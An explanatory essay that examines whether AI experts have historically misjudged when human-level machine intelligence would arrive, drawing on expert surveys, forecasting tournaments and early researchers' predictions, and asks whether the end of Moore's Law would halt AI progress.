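# Why AI experts may misjudge the approach of machine intelligence, and whether computing hardware will keep improving

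## What do the two claims say, and which terms do they rest on?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats capable people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some think it already has. People who estimate a date mostly rely on the opinions of AI specialists and on trends in computing power. There is a well-known claim about each.

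One claim is that the people who build AI are poorly placed to judge how soon it will become general. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, says, "Experts keep being surprised by how fast AI progress happens." The page does not predict a date. It cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions but could not have said in which year a weapon would be ready. On this view, not knowing the date is no reason to think it is far off.

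The other claim is that AI's future depends on whether hardware costs keep falling. The writer Eric Holloway holds a strong form of it, which johnnyb summarised for the technology site Slashdot in *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?* Holloway credits AI's power more to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on an economical chip doubles about every two years, than to advances in AI itself. He concludes that soon after chips stop improving, AI should reach a peak beyond which further investment does not pay off. The argument could fail because chips keep improving, or because AI advances by other means after they stall.

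The two claims are linked because people who distrust the experts usually forecast from a trend line instead, often one for computing power.

### Three versions of the claim about experts

The mildest complaint is that, on average, AI milestones arrive earlier than experts expect. Testing this requires many forecasts whose dates have passed. If researchers gave even odds to each of forty milestones by a certain year, about twenty should have arrived. Thirty-five would suggest that the researchers underestimated the pace of progress, and five that they overestimated it. A single miss is little evidence either way, because forecasts that are fair overall can still include a bad one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports, for example, that in 2022 researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, which was wrong by years. Even a long run of misses is weaker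 evidence than it looks, since one unforeseen advance in language models can bring forward coding, translation and essay writing together. Forecasts of AGI itself, with dates in the 2040s and later, cannot yet receive a final score.

A different complaint is that experts do no better than a simple trend line, which could be true even if their errors ran equally in both directions. The test is to continue the trend at its past rate, using only the data that existed on the day of the expert's forecast, and see which came closer. Experts should do better than the trend line if they can tell when a trend is about to change. But it is hard to choose which trend to continue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts along with other people's. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last,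 so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new, and the new rate held. He had also misread the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% counts as much as one from 10% to 20%. So even a forecast from a "simple" trend depends heavily on judgement about which data to use and how to plot them. It can also miss sudden changes in particular skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

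In the last version, experts see the progress but misread what it implies. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks events have clearly confirmed the first, which makes the absence of the predicted growth and job losses more puzzling to him. To test this version, the same people would have to forecast both what AI will be able to do and what will follow. It would gain support if they were right about abilities but wrong about consequences. Experts could err in either direction. They might overlook how much AI that writes good code speeds up AI research, or they might expect an upheaval that slow-moving firms and laws delay for decades. On the economy, at least, the record so far counts against this version. Todd notes that most forecasters expected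 no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared.

### What counts as general intelligence

Whether an expert's forecast was too slow depends on what the expert had to predict, and surveys differ on this more than is clear from their headlines. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, reports the latest published round of a survey series that began in 2016 and asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) prints the full wording for HLMI, and the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the wording for AGI.

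| | HLMI (AI Impacts) | AGI (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, except where being human is itself the advantage, as in serving on a jury | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Whom the machine must beat | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Cost | Lower than that of human workers | No more than five times that of equivalent human labour |
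| Availability | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | On the market |

A system on the market could be better than nearly every lawyer at arguing and nearly every engineer at programming, and do as well in all other desk jobs, yet cost three times as much as those workers and be unable to wire a house. It would be AGI by LEAP's definition but would fail the test for HLMI on both cost and wiring. Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that HLMI is a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones.

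The published forecasts put HLMI earlier than AGI, although the definitions suggest the opposite order. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, while the median LEAP expert in spring 2026 named 2050 for AGI. The surveys asked different people, and LEAP panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, supposing that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Still, the definitions alone are not enough to predict which date would be earlier.

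The AI Impacts surveys allow a cleaner comparison because they also include questions about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the dates should nearly coincide. In the December 2024 answers, FAOL came in 2098, 56 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and do not know the cause. They suggest that the word "occupation" may make people think of physical work, or of firms actually adopting the machines. They also suggest that answering questions about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, may change respondents' expectations about FAOL. Answers also vary with the form of the question. In the 2023 survey, researchers who gave the chance of HLMI by set years put even odds 34 years away,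 while those who gave the year for set chances put them 17 years away. Whether experts appear to have misjudged the date could therefore depend on which question they answered.

Other definitions are less demanding or use different criteria. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) had already used HLMI to mean a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A survey of 103 researchers in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists definitions based only on economic results, such as $100 billion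 in profits or 10% world economic growth.

### Which experts

The term "expert" covers people with different knowledge and interests. The AI Impacts surveys go to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in one journal. These researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that they may lack skill at forecasting. In the 2024 round, 10% responded, and staff of the leading companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

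Company staff can see models that the public cannot, but they also have careers and often money at stake. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff who answered and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups linked AI's effect on their own jobs to wider unemployment in very similar ways. They disagreed much more about how capable AI would become, which matters for the idea that insiders and outsiders merely interpret the same progress differently. Outsiders have trouble checking whether the insiders' confidence is justified. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), when METR examined Anthropic's internal records in 2026, the company removed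 the most important evidence from the public version as proprietary.

Superforecasters bring a third kind of skill. They have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, usually on subjects other than AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compares their views with those of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, superforecasters expected slower progress than AI experts did, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. The claim that experts underestimate AI may therefore be true of professors but not of chief executives.

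### Computing power and doubling times

The hardware claim needs a few units. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary calculation, such as the multiplication of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine performs per second. Take an imaginary chip that costs $20,000 and performs 10^15 FLOP/s. A thousand such chips, running without pause for a million seconds (about twelve days), perform

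10^15 × 10^3 × 10^6 = 10^24 FLOP.

If a company uses all of this to train a model, the model's training compute is 10^24 FLOP. Running the finished model takes further computation, called inference compute. If one long answer takes 10^15 FLOP, a single chip produces it in a second, and a billion such answers use as much computation as the training did.

Price-performance is computation per dollar of hardware, here 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Now let a new chip run twice as fast at the same price. The same $20 million of chips yields 2 × 10^24 FLOP in twelve days. Let researchers also find a training method that reaches the same ability with a third of the computation. Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better methods, is then

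2 × 10^24 × 3 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Effective compute has grown sixfold, but cheaper hardware accounts for only a factor of two. The company could have doubled effective compute again by spending $40 million on chips.

Holloway's argument works only if money and better methods cannot make up for chips that have stopped getting cheaper. A slowdown in AI after price-performance stalled, while budgets and methods kept growing, would support him, and continued progress through such a stall would count against him. Researchers' opinions lend him modest support. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that each of five inputs to AI had been half as large over the past decade. The researchers judged a slower fall in the cost of computing the most damaging change, though their estimates for the five were fairly close. But Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR more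 recently ruled out extra computing power as the reason for Anthropic's speed-up. That finding concerns only the acceleration, and Anthropic's use of computing power was growing throughout.

Trends in this field usually come as doubling times, the time a quantity takes to double. The conversion to yearly growth is

growth factor per year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months).

A quantity that doubles every 24 months grows by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, each year, an increase of 41%. One that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2^3, or eightfold, each year. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) puts the past growth of computing power at 60% a year, which corresponds to doubling about every 18 months. Over ten years, growth of 60% a year multiplies a quantity by about 110, while doubling every 24 months multiplies it by 32.

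The same arithmetic can be used to compare an expert forecast with a trend. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In April 2026 the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median LEAP expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast based on that pace would have been about 6.4 hours.

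### AI in December 2026

Old forecasts have to be judged against what AI can do now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models are improving fast at the skills that AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. The 80% time horizon had already doubled in the spring, from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. By September AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to Todd. That month OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carried a million-dollar prize, and solutions to hundreds of other open problems followed by October. METR's best guess is that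 Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own help accounts for some 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are professional forecasters who already expected rapid progress, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they called this acceleration "very unexpected". They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Models remain weaker where success is hard to check. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on use inside OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmark charts imply.

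## Did AI experts before 2016 expect machine intelligence too early or too late?

The best-known forecasts from the early decades of AI research were far too optimistic. They are the strongest evidence against the idea that experts underrate AI, because the field's founders made them.

### Forecasts by the founders

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell. With a colleague, the two had built a program that could discover proofs of mathematical theorems, and they expected fast progress. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also predicted that psychologists would by then express most of their theories as computer programs or as statements about such programs. The lecture was published in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when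 machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its main passages.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast. Computers had also proved no important new theorem by 1967, though they proved several in 2026. Most psychologists never took up writing programs. The music forecast is harder to assess, because a judge Simon trusted had already called one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting in 1957. Simon stood by all four forecasts in an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport (1998), calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again.

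None of the four was a forecast of AGI. Simon did say that machines would one day handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date beyond "a visible future". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that many early researchers thought chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. They were wrong about this as well as the date, because the machine that became the best chess player in the world could do almost nothing else.

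Simon's bolder forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as work on rough ground or face to face with others. But comparative advantage depends only on relative productivity. If machines were better than people at both accounting and gardening, people might still do the gardening because the machines' lead was smaller there. So Simon may have meant the forecast literally, and no machine came close to doing all human work by 1980 or 1985.

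The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates for something more ambitious still. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser collected Good's other guesses. In 1959 he expected a "really useful artificial brain" in twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 for an explosion of machine-made science, and by 1970 he had moved the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. He did much better on the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network with a strong command of language that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, which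 is a fair description of today's language models. (He also thought its artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters.)

Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" "within a generation", which would have meant some time in the 1990s. He had also overestimated the computers of his day. In 1961 he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Minsky may have been more careful in conversation. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled telling the makers of a film set in 2001 that computers would by then speak clearly but would not understand much of what they said.

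A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky should probably be left out of the record. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a rebuttal, though Muehlhauser did not have a copy. Darrach was unreliable on other points. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described following the robot down a corridor as it searched for a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Minsky later claimed that at the time he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record of Minsky endorsing that range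 dates from 1981. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, still lists the *Life* quotation without mentioning the dispute.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, based his forecasts on computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988) he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He thought machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. The supercomputer came early, but humanlike intelligence did not come with it. Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that Virginia Tech had just reached his target by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. His later dates have not passed, and in 2026 they look far more reasonable than Simon's or Minsky's did when they fell due. Moravec's earlier expectations were less accurate. In 1974 he thought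 an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the necessary computing power in about ten years, and at the end of the 1970s he thought a smaller effort could do it in about twenty.

### Sceptics, and errors in the other direction

Other experts of the period expected much less. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. When Minsky offered some optimistic bets at a panel in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked whether he would live long enough to see them settled. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Most respondents chose a date that had passed by 2022, so even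 this more cautious group was mostly too early. The result is rough because, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out, Michie does not seem to have offered an option between 20 and 50 years.

Some experts were too pessimistic. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the best at the board game Go, guessed in *Wired* that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, about eight years sooner than Coulom had guessed. Experts therefore erred in both directions, since another specialist had expected success at chess thirty years too early.

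Forecasts about chess and Go can be proven too early or too late because machines have now mastered both games. Until AGI exists, a forecast of its arrival can only be proven too early, which happens when the predicted date passes. Even a long list of failed predictions therefore cannot show that experts as a group expected AGI too soon. A better test uses all the forecasts from a given period, including those whose dates have not yet passed.

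### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered them from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, so "between 2020 and 2040" would become 2030. If someone gave even odds of AI by a certain year, he used that year.

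Armstrong and Sotala already had reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, and people who predict AGI get almost none. It is also easier to predict how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

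The predictions in the collection disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Many placed AI about twenty years ahead. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to these forecasts. They also described a common explanation for the cluster, that twenty years is soon enough for the predictor's work to matter now but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's career.

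Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that their published data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and had counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). That label included non-experts who relied on experts' opinions and excluded experts who used a model or an argument. Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

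Armstrong then compared how far in the future four groups expected AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives median dates for the same groups, based on an edited version of the data.

| Group | Share placing AI 10–25 years ahead | Share placing AI more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
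| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected AGI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, though the medians rest on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each remaining group. The AGI researchers may have known more about the subject, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it.

For its own analysis, AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few that the collection had missed. Predictions from before and after 2000 implied similar waits, but all six from before 1980 implied waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 0.5^6, or 1.6%. AI Impacts also found that dates from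 surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. One would expect this if people with startling views are keener to publish them, and it suggests that Simon, Good and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues.

AI Impacts also rejected Armstrong and Sotala's inference from the failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people said that AI was 10, 20 and 30 years away. By the end of 2010, all three groups who said 10 years would have been wrong, along with two of the groups who said 20 and one of those who said 30. Ten-year predictions would then make up half of the failed predictions but only a third of all predictions. Short predictions fail first, so if the failed predictions resemble the whole collection, newer predictions must differ from older ones.

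Predictors who keep putting AGI twenty years away, decade after decade, may be ignoring the evidence, but AI Impacts points out that reasonable forecasts can also stay the same as time passes. Someone who gives AGI a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year should give it about a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, because 0.966^20 is about 0.5. If ten years pass without AGI and this person learns nothing else, they should still give it about a 50% chance of arriving within the next twenty years.

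### Do people predict AGI within their own lifetimes?

Some people also suspect that predictors hope AI will save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to a colleague, the dates they gave matched the years they would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) proposed a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly gathered predictions of the "Singularity", the arrival of superhuman AI and the upheaval that would follow. Assuming, generously, that everyone would live to 100, he found that half of the predictions fell before the predictor's death.

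The collected AI predictions do not support the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and in only 12 of them (22%) was the predicted date within five years of the expected death. If everyone expected AGI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. In AI Impacts' data the correlation is practically zero (−0.017). The data also give little support to the looser claim that people expect AI before they die. In an early count that assumed a lifespan of about 80 years, 31 of 65 predicted dates fell within the predictor's life and 34 after it.

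AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the pattern Maes reported might be real for mind copying, which could directly save a person from death, but human-level AI would not obviously do so. These tests do not rule out other kinds of wishful thinking, such as hoping that one's own research will soon matter.

### Funding collapses

The early optimism later hurt the field's funding. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple neural networks could do. Funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing, although larger networks later became the basis of modern AI. Around 1973 the US military's research agency, DARPA, reduced its spending on AI, and a critical report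 by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Histories of the field differ on how severe this "AI winter" was. One, by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because the promise of useful applications kept attracting money.

The boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks most of the excitement was about such products and had little to do with general intelligence. Even so, senior researchers at a 1984 panel warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster, and the term "AI winter" originated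 there.

Another downturn did follow. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026), Horgan recalls that before he visited Minsky in 1993, colleagues advised him not to ask too bluntly about AI's decline. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that scores of robotics start-ups had gone out of business and waves of researchers had become discouraged.

Disappointments like these may have made later researchers cautious about forecasting. According to Muehlhauser, the MIRI collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by David Waltz, an AI scientist, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. Researchers who published predictions after 2000 still expected waits about as long as earlier predictors had, so if researchers became more cautious, they mostly did so by not publishing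 predictions.

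## How have experts' forecasts since 2016 compared with what happened?

Since 2016, the record of forecasts has depended less on who chooses to publish a prediction, because AI Impacts has asked researchers directly. Tournaments and panels have also collected forecasts of test scores, prices and dates, many of which can now be checked. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do underestimated how fast it would improve. Forecasts of computing power and AI's practical use have a more mixed record.

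### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. The questions hardly changed over the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the results of those rounds can be compared. In 2016 the combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Portfolio reports that this date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The wait until that date therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

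AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey answers in September 2026. It had sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who published at any of five conferences or in one journal in 2023. Of the 2,052 who replied, it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. About nine in ten researchers did not reply, so the sample could differ from the field as a whole. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits they could compare, but it does not show whether people with strong views about AI's future were more likely to answer.

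The forecast date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 12 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two and had 2,778 respondents instead of 738, so a different mix of people may explain part of the change.

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the way they were revised is a reason to think the earlier respondents may have given too little weight to the possibility of fast progress. If a group weighs all the evidence properly, new evidence should be as likely to make its date later as earlier, yet all three revisions made the date earlier. However, one surprise, the success of language models, could account for most of the change.

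The dates for full automation of labour (FAOL) are much less stable. The year by which it was given a 50% chance moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024, which is 66 years earlier after about two and a half years. The latest date is still 56 years later than the one for HLMI. Depending on which of the two is cited, someone can say that researchers expect machines to take over all work in the 2040s or around the end of the century.

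*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the individual answers from the 2023 survey. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median respondent said 20, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50. For FAOL, the median was 70 years, and the middle 70% ranged from 20 to 200.

The headline dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines such different answers. It fits a curve to each person's forecast and then averages the probabilities for each year, which can produce a date that hardly anyone believes in. If half of the respondents were sure that FAOL would arrive by 2100 and the other half were sure that it would not, the average for 2100 would be 50%, although nobody gave it even odds. Adamczewski found a somewhat similar split in the real answers. The probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 fell into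 two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. Opinion about HLMI was less polarised.

Adamczewski's preferred analysis combines the HLMI and FAOL questions and takes the median probability for each year instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than 2047, the date most people quote from the same survey. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average here, and recommends against quoting a single year. Researchers' expectations have clearly moved earlier, since the dates for both HLMI and FAOL did, but 2042 is only one of several defensible summaries of what they think.

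### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a more direct test because many of its questions were about the near future. In 2022 it put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The outcomes of 38 are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

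Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. Another was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

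| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect more from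 technology.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to continue the current trend. The Institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

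This result gives some support to the idea that experts do no better than a trend line, but it combines all the subjects, so it does not show how the two rules would have done on AI alone. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

Some people give the superforecasters' answers little weight. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that they made their forecasts before ChatGPT, did not seem to know much about AI, had earned their reputation on short-term political questions, and were very wrong about computing power. These objections don't explain why the AI experts in the tournament also gave low probabilities to the results.

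The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's scorecard

LEAP began in the summer of 2025, so its members had already seen ChatGPT and the fast progress that followed. They still underestimated how much AI would improve in the next year. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

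The miss is a little less striking than it looks, because GPT-5.2's score came from only 15 problems, of which it solved five. A reader of the Institute's post noted that no earlier model had solved more than one, but that earlier models had together solved three different problems. By that measure, GPT-5.2 added two. Panellists also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

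Forecasts for the FrontierMath problems were further off. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic about AI's progress than most of the others, expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026, close to his forecast for 2030.

METR's time horizons also grew faster than the panel forecast. By May 2026 the 80% time horizon had almost reached the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected for December. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. Experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. METR had measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened. From that starting point, the experts' December forecast implied a doubling every seven months, but their 2030 forecast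 implied one about every 20 months, so they apparently expected progress to slow down soon.

The money AI companies earn also grew faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasts of AI's use at work were closer. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

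Todd's scorecard from October 2026 covers the previous 18 months. The public and the superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three fell within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may still prove too optimistic. Todd chose the forecasts himself, and several of them measure much the same thing, so the scorecard is weaker evidence than its long list of misses suggests. The LEAP surveys are better evidence because the panellists wrote down numbers in advance, in answer to questions someone else had set.

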